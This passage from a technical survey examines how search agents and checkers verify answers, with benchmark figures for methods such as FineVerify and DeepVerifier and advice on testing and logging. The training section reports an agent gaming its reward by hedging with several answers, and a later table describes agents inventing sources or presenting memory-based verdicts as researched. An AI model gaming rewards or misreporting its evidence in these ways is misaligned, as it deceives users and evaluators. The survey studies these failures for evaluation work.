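| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

Checking an answer takes much less work than finding one on BrowseComp, but only a little less on GAIA. On xbench-DeepSearch, a set of Chinese search questions, Zeng and colleagues judged finding and checking about equally hard. Adding a checker raised GLM-4.5's score on this set only from 67.6% to 68.0%. One question asks how many tokens of context OpenAI's codex-1 agent supports, and confirming the right answer takes nearly as much searching as finding it. The question about London Bridge is similar, because the checker also has to look up the single date it depends on.

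When checking an answer takes less computation than finding one, checking can be a better use of computation than more searching. The checker in the study was the same search agent with a different prompt. It listed the conditions in the question, searched for evidence on each, and scored the answer by the share of conditions it had confirmed. The table shows the results on 100 BrowseComp questions.

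| Method | GLM-4.5 accuracy | Extra tool calls | K2 accuracy | Extra tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 8 runs | 35.7% | – | about 10% | – |
| Majority vote of 32 runs | 40.8% | about 560 | 15.2% | about 370 |
| 8 runs, votes weighted by the checker's scores | 45% | about 100 | 18% | about 77 |

Voting works poorly on these questions because the right answer may turn up in only one or two runs. With 16 runs per question, K2 produced the right answer at least once on about 34% of questions, but a majority vote selected it on only about 12%.

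Checking accounts for only part of the study's largest gains, which also come from longer searches and more runs. GLM-4.5 rose from 19% to 54% on BrowseComp with 32 runs per question. A model that searches well may still check poorly. Tongyi DeepResearch was the strongest searcher of the four open models that the study extended in this way, but it was a poor checker, so Zeng and colleagues had GLM-4.5 check its answers.

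A check that takes few tool calls can still be wrong. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, finds that models are often less accurate at judging answers than at solving the same tasks. It tests them on multiple-choice reasoning, programming and problems with several steps. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. They judged better when they had explicit criteria.

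The two findings are compatible because Zeng and colleagues studied questions with conditions that a model can look up one by one, while the ICLR paper covers tasks that depend mainly on reasoning. Checking a program, for example, may require working through the same logic as writing it.

*Hard2Verify* seems to offer only weak support for the more optimistic view. Three models checked their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and they consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. That standard is low, because if 60% of the steps are right, a checker that marks every step as right already scores 60%.

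*Variation in Verification* tested 14 open models and GPT-4o without search on 12 sets of problems, and found that errors from weak models were easier to detect than errors from strong ones. A checker that works well today may therefore need replacing when the answering model improves.

### FineVerify: checking one condition at a time

Zeng and colleagues ask the checker for a single overall score. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, have it judge each condition separately and let a fixed rule calculate the score:

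1. **Split the question.** The model turns the question into a list of conditions that a right answer must meet. It uses the same list for every candidate.
2. **Propose.** The model searches and gives a candidate answer.
3. **Check.** The model searches for evidence on each condition and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found.
4. **Score.** The score is the share of conditions marked as supported. The other two labels count as zero.
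5. **Stop or repeat.** If every condition is supported, the system returns that candidate. Otherwise it tries another one, up to a set limit (four in the main tests), and then returns the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose a model must name a bridge that opened to road traffic in the 1970s, replaced a ferry, was built by a county council and appeared on a postage stamp. The model wrongly proposes Tarnwick Bridge on its first run and correctly proposes Aldmere Bridge on its second. Both bridges are invented.

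| Condition | Tarnwick Bridge | Aldmere Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Opened to road traffic in the 1970s | Supported | Supported |
| Replaced a ferry | Not found | Supported |
| Built by a county council | Not found | Supported |
| Appeared on a postage stamp | Supported | Not found |
| **Score if "not found" counts as 0** | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Score if "not found" counts as 1** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

FineVerify's rule selects Aldmere. If "not found" counted as support, Tarnwick would get a perfect score, and the system would return it without evaluating Aldmere.

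Zhao and colleagues tested the lenient rule on BrowseComp-Plus, where it lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 60.5% to 50.5%. A single run without checking scored 49.5%, so the lenient rule removed nearly all of the gain. In a small sample of wrong answers, GPT-5-mini marked 52% of the conditions as not found and only 5% as contradicted, so most wrong answers would lose few points under the lenient rule. Giving "not found" half a point scored 61.0%, about the same as giving it nothing.

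Scoring "not found" as zero makes sense for ranking, because the same conditions apply to every candidate. Aldmere Bridge is the best candidate, but its verdict should be "undecided" because the stamp is still missing.

The strict rule also gives a contradicted condition the same score as one with missing evidence. A bridge with three supported conditions and one contradicted would tie with Aldmere at 0.75, even though reliable evidence rules it out. A checker should drop such a candidate before comparing scores.

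### How much FineVerify adds

Zhao and colleagues tested FineVerify on 564 questions from four sets. The table shows average accuracy. Every method except the single run used the same four candidates.

| Method | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 59.2% | 71.3% |
| Majority vote | 60.1% | 73.1% |
| One overall score from a checker | 64.7% | 75.2% |
| Candidate with the highest stated confidence | 65.8% | 75.5% |
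| Model combines the four answers into one | 66.3% | 76.8% |
| FineVerify | 67.4% | 76.9% |

FineVerify raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 8.2 points over a single run, while choosing the candidate answer with the highest stated confidence raised it by 6.6 points. Compared with combining the answers, FineVerify got about six more questions right with GPT-5-mini and one more with Gemini 3 Flash. Either difference could be due to chance.

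FineVerify's advantage over combining answers may be greater when there are more candidates. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5-mini reached 70.0% accuracy using FineVerify on 16 runs, while accuracy from combining answers levelled off after 12 runs. With four runs, FineVerify cost $0.45 per question and combining answers cost $0.48, compared with $0.11 for a single run.

Zhao and colleagues had used FineVerify's own output to look for mistakes in their 200 BrowseComp-Plus test questions, and had confirmed ten by hand and corrected them. One question assumed that the person who wrote an article about an animated film had also won an architecture medal. FineVerify found no evidence for this, and the writer and the medalist turned out to be two people with the same name.

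Corrections found this way could favour FineVerify, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on 150 other questions that they left unchanged. Accuracy rose from 53.3% with a single run to 64.0% with FineVerify, so the gain over a single run doesn't depend on the corrections. But the overall-score method reached 63.3%, a difference of one question from FineVerify.

According to the published figures, GPT-5-mini with FineVerify got about 184 of the 564 questions wrong. On about 145 of these, none of the four candidates was correct. On the other 39 or so, FineVerify chose a wrong answer even though a correct one was available. Better selection could therefore fix only about a fifth of the errors.

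FineVerify always returns an answer, so it gives a wrong one whenever all the candidates are wrong. Requiring a minimum score would catch some of these cases but probably not all. Zhao and colleagues examined five of Gemini's wrong answers and found that the model had marked 81% of the conditions as supported. Most of those labels were accurate, because a wrong answer can meet nearly every condition.

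The method also depends on how well the model judges individual conditions. Human reviewers agreed with about 96% of the judgments they sampled from each of the two models. *KnowGPO* (2026) compared models that read a search record and decided which conditions it supported. DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed with human labels 94.7% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 74.6%. Weaker models tended to focus on the latest result and miss evidence from earlier searches.

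FineVerify uses the same model to propose and check answers. Lu and colleagues found that checkers from a different model family brought the largest gains, and that this advantage tended to grow with stronger models. Their tests didn't involve search, but it would be easy to try a checker from a different family in FineVerify.

### DeepVerifier: looking for familiar mistakes

FineVerify starts from the conditions in the question. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepVerifier, which instead starts from the mistakes that search agents tend to make.

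To identify those mistakes, they ran an agent on 90 tasks and compared its failed attempts with human solutions. Two annotators recorded 555 errors, which the researchers sorted into five classes and thirteen subclasses:

- **Finding sources** was the largest class and included relying on the wrong evidence and running searches that were too general.
- **Reasoning** came next, with premature conclusions, misread evidence and overconfident claims.
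- **Understanding the problem** covered misread tasks.
- **Action errors** were mistakes in carrying out a step.
- **Reaching the step limit** often followed from an earlier mistake.

DeepVerifier uses this list as a rubric. A model first summarises the agent's run, noting each source and what the agent took from it. It then looks for behaviour that matches a known type of error and writes up to three questions that could expose an error, such as whether a particular source states a particular fact. A second agent searches for the answers. A judge then scores the original answer from 1 (entirely incorrect) to 4 (entirely correct), and the system rejects answers that score 1 or 2.

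Wan and colleagues compared DeepVerifier with two simpler versions on web tasks from GAIA, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout. They report F1 scores for catching wrong answers. Their percentages fit a set of 90 answers, 42 of them wrong and 48 right, which gives the counts in this table:

| Checker | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without follow-up searches | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 | 60.0% | 25.0 |
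| Search agent without targeted questions | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 | 72.2% | 61.5 |
| DeepVerifier | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 | 75.6% | 73.2 |

The judge without searches accepted 36 of the 42 wrong answers, much like the lenient closed-book checkers in SAGE. The agent without targeted questions tended to solve the whole task again and repeat the original mistakes.

DeepVerifier's F1 score is about 12 points higher than that agent's, but its overall accuracy is only about 3 points higher. It rejected ten more wrong answers but also seven more right ones, so it gave three more correct verdicts overall. F1 understates the problem of rejecting right answers because it gives no credit for accepting them. DeepVerifier is the better choice if a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection, but the gain is small if they matter equally.

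### When feedback spoils right answers

Wan and colleagues then used DeepVerifier to guide revisions. Each time it rejected an answer, the agent received instructions and tried again, until DeepVerifier accepted an answer or the system reached its limit. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on all of GAIA rose from about 52% to a peak of 60.1% after four rounds and was about 59% after ten.

The results on two other sets were less steady:

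| Question set | No feedback | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xbench-DeepSearch | 41% | 42% | 47% | 41% | 45% | 44% |
| BrowseComp | 5% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% |

During repeated feedback, DeepVerifier sometimes rejected a correct answer, and the agent then replaced it with a wrong one. Wan and colleagues report that the agent at first repaired wrong answers more often than it spoiled correct ones, but repairs quickly became rarer while correct answers continued to turn wrong in later rounds. This is an example of the break-even rule with a falling repair rate.

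The peak figures are also slightly higher than a user should expect, because picking the best round requires knowing the right answers. Without them, a user would have to fix the number of rounds in advance or stop when DeepVerifier accepts an answer.

Other attempts at revision did more harm than good. *Vestrum* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds AI agents, reports two from its development tests. One step that rewrote final answers fixed one and spoiled three, lowering the score from 17 to 15 out of 48. An auditor that reviewed finished answers changed 22 of them, improving two and making six worse. These numbers are all small. In their development notes, the researchers blame constant checking for casting doubt on correct answers. Their final design checks notes as the agent writes them and does not revise the answer.

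### Training an agent to check its evidence

An agent can also learn to check what it finds before it answers. In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 questions about pictures. One question in the study requires the agent to identify a bird and look up how long its eggs take to hatch.

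After each search, the agent labels every result 1 if it is useful and 0 if it isn't. During training, GPT-5 is given the correct answer and labels the same results. The agent earns a higher reward if its labels agree with GPT-5's, but only when its final answer is also correct. Other parts of the reward encourage good queries and discourage searching on questions that the original model could answer without tools. The agent doesn't use GPT-5 after training.

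The table shows how accurately agents answer two sets of picture questions using search. It does not measure how well they check finished answers.

| Agent | FVQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training method | 56.4% | 55.1% |
| With a penalty for needless searches | 59.9% | 57.0% |
| With GPT-5 filtering queries and results | 60.6% | 58.3% |
| Trained to filter its own results | 64.2% | 64.1% |

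The fully trained agent also searched less often, on 61% of FVQA questions compared with 80% for the agent with the earlier method. On three other question sets, a fully trained version scored about 1 to 9 points higher than the earlier method.

Surprisingly, a small model's own filtering worked better than GPT-5's. Much of the gain may come from better queries and better decisions about when to search, which the training also rewarded. The experiments don't separate these effects, so they don't show how accurately the agent judges its results.

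The training also showed that an agent can easily exploit a reward. When another language model graded the final answers, the agent learned to hedge and give several answers at once. When Sathish and colleagues rewarded good queries without penalising needless searches, the agent searched on nearly every question. A checker trained in a similar way could learn to write verdicts that score well whether or not they are correct, so its training should use known right answers where possible.

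### Select, revise, search again or abstain

The right next step depends on what the checks found:

| What the checks found | Next step |
|---|---|
| One candidate has reliable support for every condition, and no rival does | Select it |
| Two candidates have reliable support for every condition | Look for a difference between them, or report both if the question allows both |
| Reliable evidence contradicts the answer and supports another | Revise the answer, then check the new one |
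| A condition is open and another search could settle it | Search again |
| Every candidate contradicts reliable evidence | Look for new candidates |
| The budget has run out, or no available source can settle the question | Abstain |

For London Bridge, the history that gives 1973 both contradicts 1894 and supplies a replacement, so the system can revise the answer. If the checker had found only that 1894 was the date of Tower Bridge, it would have shown that the answer was wrong without supplying the right date. The system should then search again, because a revision from the model's memory could produce another wrong date, such as 1831.

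A checker can be right to find full support for two candidate answers. One BrowseComp-Plus question asked for a professional video-game player's previous team, and FineVerify found support for more than one team because the player had belonged to several.

A system should keep its original answer unless a revision has better support when both are checked against the same conditions. FineVerify already follows this rule when it compares candidates, replacing an earlier one only if a later one scores higher. DeepVerifier's loop could do the same, which might stop it from replacing some correct answers with wrong ones, but Wan and colleagues didn't test this.

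*When to Trust the Cheap Check* studies rules for when a system should accept or reject an answer using a low-effort check, and when it should abstain and send the answer to a more demanding check, such as human review. The reviewer needs more than a score. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) proposes that a checker should state its claims explicitly, record the source of the evidence for each, and abstain when it can't decide. For Aldmere Bridge, the reviewer would then know that only the postage stamp was left to check.

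## Testing a checking loop before relying on it

A checker's overall accuracy shows how often its verdicts are wrong, but not which step causes the errors. A developer who blames the search engine may pay for a better one when the problem is a summary that drops the sentence needed to judge the answer. Running the same cases with different evidence helps find the cause.

### Four runs on the same cases

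The test cases should include both right and wrong answers, each with saved pages that settle it. They should resemble the questions the system will face, and most should concern facts that the model can't judge from memory. The model and the verdict prompt stay the same in each run:

1. **Closed-book.** The checker sees only the question and the candidate answer.
2. **Live search.** The checking loop runs as it would for users.
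3. **Gold evidence.** The checker reads the full saved pages and does no searching.
4. **Summarised gold evidence.** The checker reads what the loop's own summariser makes of those pages.

A fall in accuracy between the third and fourth runs points to compression. Errors that remain in the third run come from the checker's judgement or from wrong labels in the test set. A gap between live search and the fourth run means the loop isn't getting the evidence it needs, either because the search engine doesn't find it or because the checker stops too soon. A fifth run that makes the loop continue for a few more rounds can distinguish between these two causes.

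The table shows the accuracy of four invented checkers.

| Run | Checker A | Checker B | Checker C | Checker D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Live search | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Live search, extra rounds | 69% | 85% | 69% | 69% |
| Summarised gold evidence | 90% | 90% | 71% | 72% |
| Gold evidence | 92% | 92% | 92% | 73% |
| **Main fault** | Retrieval | Stopping | Compression | Judgement |

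All four checkers score 68% with live search, but each needs a different repair. Real checkers usually have several faults at once, so the differences will be less clear. The Llama models that Usmanova and colleagues tested resemble Checker A, since they were 14 to 22 points more accurate with gold evidence than with retrieved passages.

Gold evidence also makes judging easier than it is in practice, because it comes without distracting pages. Adding irrelevant pages from the live run shows how much they affect the checker's judgments. Another run can block the pages that support the right answer, as *LiveBrowseComp* did, to test whether the checker returns "undecided".

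### Where one fact-checker's errors arose

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the gold evidence through a fact-checking system, using 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. The model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, is far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The system searched two collections. The small one held little except the gold evidence. The full one held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for the AVeriTeC claims, 72,768 archived web documents. After each search, the software passed up to eight passages to the model for a verdict.

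The table covers the system's errors after a single search, on claims with gold evidence. It sorts them by the first point at which some of that evidence was missing.

| What happened to the gold evidence | Small collection | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| The collection lacked it | 0 | 37 (41%) |
| The search missed it | 0 | 28 (31%) |
| The software left it out of the eight passages | 2 (3%) | 3 (3%) |
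| The run failed for technical reasons | 4 (6%) | 2 (2%) |
| It reached the model, but the verdict was wrong | 56 (90%) | 20 (22%) |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

Nearly all the errors with the small collection came after retrieval, while about three quarters of those with the full collection involved missing evidence. But the missing gold evidence may not have caused those errors. The full collection lacked at least one cited page for 60 AVeriTeC claims, and the system still got 23 of them right, presumably from other pages or from memory. The full-collection figures for AVeriTeC also count a page as found if any part of it reached the model, even an irrelevant part.

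The table has no row for search control, the decisions about what to search for and when to stop. Pavlíček and colleagues tested search control by comparing the single search with more elaborate methods. With the full collection, two methods that let the model ask follow-up questions changed accuracy by −2 to +3 points. An agent that chose its own searches gained 4 points on FEVER and 6 on AVeriTeC but lost 5 on FEVER 2.0, and all three differences could be due to chance. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points below the single search and made almost nine times as many model calls.

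The agent also delivered complete gold evidence for fewer claims than the single search did. A larger model might plan its searches better, but the study didn't test one in that role.

### When a safeguard overturns a right verdict

Some errors that look like poor judgement came from the system's safeguards. After the model gives a verdict, a set of rules checks its reply and can change the verdict to "not enough information". With the small collection, the verdicts on AVeriTeC were right for 71 of 100 claims before the rules were applied and 65 afterwards.

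The most damaging rule is meant for claims that report what someone said. When a claim contains a word such as "declared", the model must check whether the evidence establishes who said what and when. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered the rule because the software read "states" as a verb. The rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of which had been right.

In 33 cases, the system answered "not enough information" although the model had received the complete gold evidence and that evidence supported a definite verdict. The model had abstained in 15 of these cases, and the rules had overturned its definite verdict in the other 18. The model's abstentions often reflected a strict standard of proof. For example, when the evidence described a film as science fiction, the model did not count this as refuting the claim that it was a horror film.

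In five of the 18, the model's reasoning led to "refuted" but it wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The rules detected the mismatch but could only abstain. Taking the verdict from the model's assessments of the individual passages would have corrected all five.

The effect of such rules depends on the model. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical passages, one model gained four correct verdicts from a slightly different set of rules, while another lost fifteen. A developer who changes the model should retest the rules by comparing the verdicts before and after the rules are applied.

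Small differences between runs also call for caution. Repeating the single search with the same settings changed 20 of 293 verdicts with the small collection and 32 with the full one, although the model's input was almost always identical. Accuracy on FEVER 2.0 fell from 57.0% to 51.6% in the second full-collection run. Running each condition at least twice and counting the verdicts that improved and those that got worse helps show whether a difference is real. If only ten verdicts change, the split must be at least nine to one for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

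### When the reference labels are wrong

A test also depends on labels marking which answers are right, and even specialists get many of these wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports in their own fields. The claims included hidden test items with known labels. Some of these items were true, and others had been altered to contain an error, such as a reversed cause or a missing qualification.

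The specialists were right on only 60.8% of the 143 hidden items, so they made about 56 mistakes. Only 23 of the items were true claims, so the specialists must have misjudged at least 33 of the 120 altered ones. Natural errors may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones, so 60.8% isn't a general estimate of expert accuracy.

Huang and colleagues then used disagreements with automatic checkers to improve the labels:

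1. A checker judges every claim.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its verdict with evidence and reasons.
3. An expert compares this with the reasons for the current label and changes the label if the checker's case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the checker against the updated labels.

Over three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, the experts' accuracy on the hidden items rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the first round, they corrected 32 of their mistakes after seeing a checker's correct verdict, and a wrong verdict misled them only four times. But on 16 items both the expert and the checker were wrong, and the audit corrected none of these because it reviewed only disagreements.

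The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, uses the whole report as context and summarises the documents it finds. It then runs follow-up queries on each document to recover details the summary left out. The table compares it with SAFE and with GPT-Researcher, a report-writing agent the researchers adapted for checking. The false acceptance rates are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

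| Checker | Accuracy | False rejection | False acceptance | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 59% | about 20% | not given |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 1% | about 78% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 11% | about 44% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 12% | about 25% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | about 20% | not given |

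SAFE, which reads only search snippets, rejected most of the true claims, while GPT-Researcher accepted nearly everything. Accuracy alone would not show this difference. Checking ten claims together cut DeepFact-Eval's cost by more than 80% but also made it less accurate, mostly because it accepted more false claims.

The comparison probably favours DeepFact-Eval, because it challenged the labels in the last two rounds and SAFE and GPT-Researcher had no chance to do so. DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy also rose on two existing sets of claims after the researchers reviewed its disagreements with the labels. On SciFact it went up by 10.1 points, to 94.7%, and on Factcheck-Bench by 11 points, to 93.0%. Some of those labels were clearly doubtful, but a review limited to disagreements can only raise a checker's score.

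Labelling errors distort some error rates more than others. Suppose a test set has 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and 5% of the labels in each group are incorrect. Then 140 answers are labelled wrong, but 45 of them are actually right. A perfect checker would accept those 45, so its false acceptance rate would appear to be 32%, even though its measured accuracy would be 95%. This problem gets worse as the answering model improves, because a few mislabelled right answers can outnumber the real errors.

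Before anyone relies on a false acceptance rate, a reviewer should examine the cases counted as false acceptances and a random sample of cases where the checker and the label agree. The reviewer shouldn't know which verdict came from the checker. If any labels are corrected, every checker in the comparison needs a new score.

### Real references that don't support the claim

A checker can cite a source that doesn't exist, or one that exists but doesn't support the claim. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures in models' answers to questions about law, research and medicine. Each conversation had three turns, and the models had to cite sources for their factual claims. A separate programming test checked for invented software packages and functions.

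For the cited answers, their checking system works as follows:

1. A model extracts individual claims together with their references.
2. For each claim, it searches the web up to five times and stops when it considers the evidence sufficient.
3. The system opens web pages and PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether the reference is real and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model with its own search tool takes over.

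On about 120 claims about research, the system agreed with human raters 97.0% of the time on whether a reference was real and 87.9% on whether it supported the claim. SAFE's rates were 94.0% and 81.8%. The two human raters agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time, so judging support remains the system's weaker part.

Across all four subjects, web search lowered the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode. But GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

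The table uses the published figures for research questions to show the two kinds of failure separately, each as a share of all the claims checked.

| Model | False reference | Real reference that doesn't support the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

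Search removed most of the false references for both models, but it barely changed the share of GPT-5.2's claims whose references existed but didn't support them. Fan and colleagues point out that GPT cited more research papers, often available only as PDFs that the models couldn't open, while Claude cited more encyclopedias. These aren't rates of false statements, because a claim can be true even if its reference doesn't support it.

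The study tested how models answer questions, not how they check answers. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. But testing only whether a checker's links work would miss the more common failure.

### Right answers from failed searches

A failed check can still produce the right verdict. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (Wu, Gao and Yang, 2026) describes six ways this can happen when agents use search to answer questions about pictures. The examples here apply them to a checker.

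| Silent failure | What the model does | Example in a check |
|---|---|---|
| Modality shortcut | Answers without properly using the picture | Judges an answer about a photographed bridge from the text alone |
| Phantom grounding | Cites a real page that doesn't support its claim | Cites a page about traffic on London Bridge for its opening year |
| Wrong evidence, right answer | Relies on something false | Rejects 1894 because it thinks the present bridge opened in 1831 |
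| Over-retrieval laundering | Searches repeatedly without success, then answers from memory | Rejects 1894 from memory but presents the verdict as researched |
| Cross-modal contradiction | Follows a text that conflicts with the picture | Trusts the caption "London Bridge" under a photograph of Tower Bridge |
| Provenance hallucination | Invents a source | Cites an official history that no search returned |

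A checker that rejects 1894 because of the 1831 date gets full marks for accuracy, but it will accept 1831 if that is the next candidate answer.

Wu and colleagues ran four models on 200 questions each, with a limit of ten tool calls. Many runs ended without an answer, mostly because they reached that limit.

| Model | Runs with an answer | Right, all runs | Right, answered runs only | Right with no silent failure, answered runs only |
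|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 124 | 39.0% | 61.3% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 136 | 25.0% | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 133 | 21.5% | 31.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 20.0% | 22.9% | 22.3% |

About 16 of the 207 right answers (8%) involved a silent failure. Gemini 3.1 had the most silent failures, partly because it had the most right answers. Leaving out unfinished runs changed its score far more than silent failures did, so a report on a checker should include the runs that produced no verdict.

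The 8% is a rough figure. When a judge from another model family reviewed 100 of the runs, it agreed closely with the first judge on which answers were right (a kappa of 0.82). They agreed less on the kinds of silent failure, with kappas from 0.03 to 0.47 for the five kinds where it could be calculated. The categories are therefore more useful for reading logs than for scoring a checker automatically.

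### What to log and report

To trace a wrong verdict to its cause, a developer needs a record of each step:

- the question, the candidate answer, and the closed-book verdict from the test run;
- every query, the results in order, and the pages the checker opened, with their full text and the date;
- every summary, and the exact text that the model read before its verdict;
- the model's verdict, confidence and cited passage, before any rule changed them;
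- the final verdict, any rule that changed it, and the reason the search ended;
- the model version, settings, number of calls, cost and any technical errors.

The error rates should keep right and wrong answers apart:

| Figure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | Wrong answers passed, divided by all wrong answers |
| False rejection rate | Right answers rejected, divided by all right answers |
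| Undecided rate | Undecided verdicts, divided by all answers, separately for right and wrong ones |
| Errors among passed answers | Wrong answers passed, divided by all answers passed |
| Unsupported citations | Citations that don't support the verdict, divided by all citations checked |
| Unfinished runs | Runs without a verdict, divided by all runs |
| Effect of search | Closed-book verdicts that search corrected, and those it spoiled |
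| Repeatability | Verdicts that change when the same run is repeated |

False rejections are easy to overlook because users never see the answers the system withheld. The undecided rate matters because a checker that abstains on every case is useless, even though it makes no false acceptances or false rejections.

A low false acceptance rate also means little if the test contained few wrong answers. If a checker accepts none of 20 wrong answers, its actual false acceptance rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With no false acceptances among 100 wrong answers, the upper limit falls to about 3%. If the answering model is right 95% of the time, a random sample would need about 2,000 answers to include 100 wrong ones. It is therefore usually easier to measure the false acceptance rate on a collection of known errors and use a separate random sample to estimate how common errors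 are.
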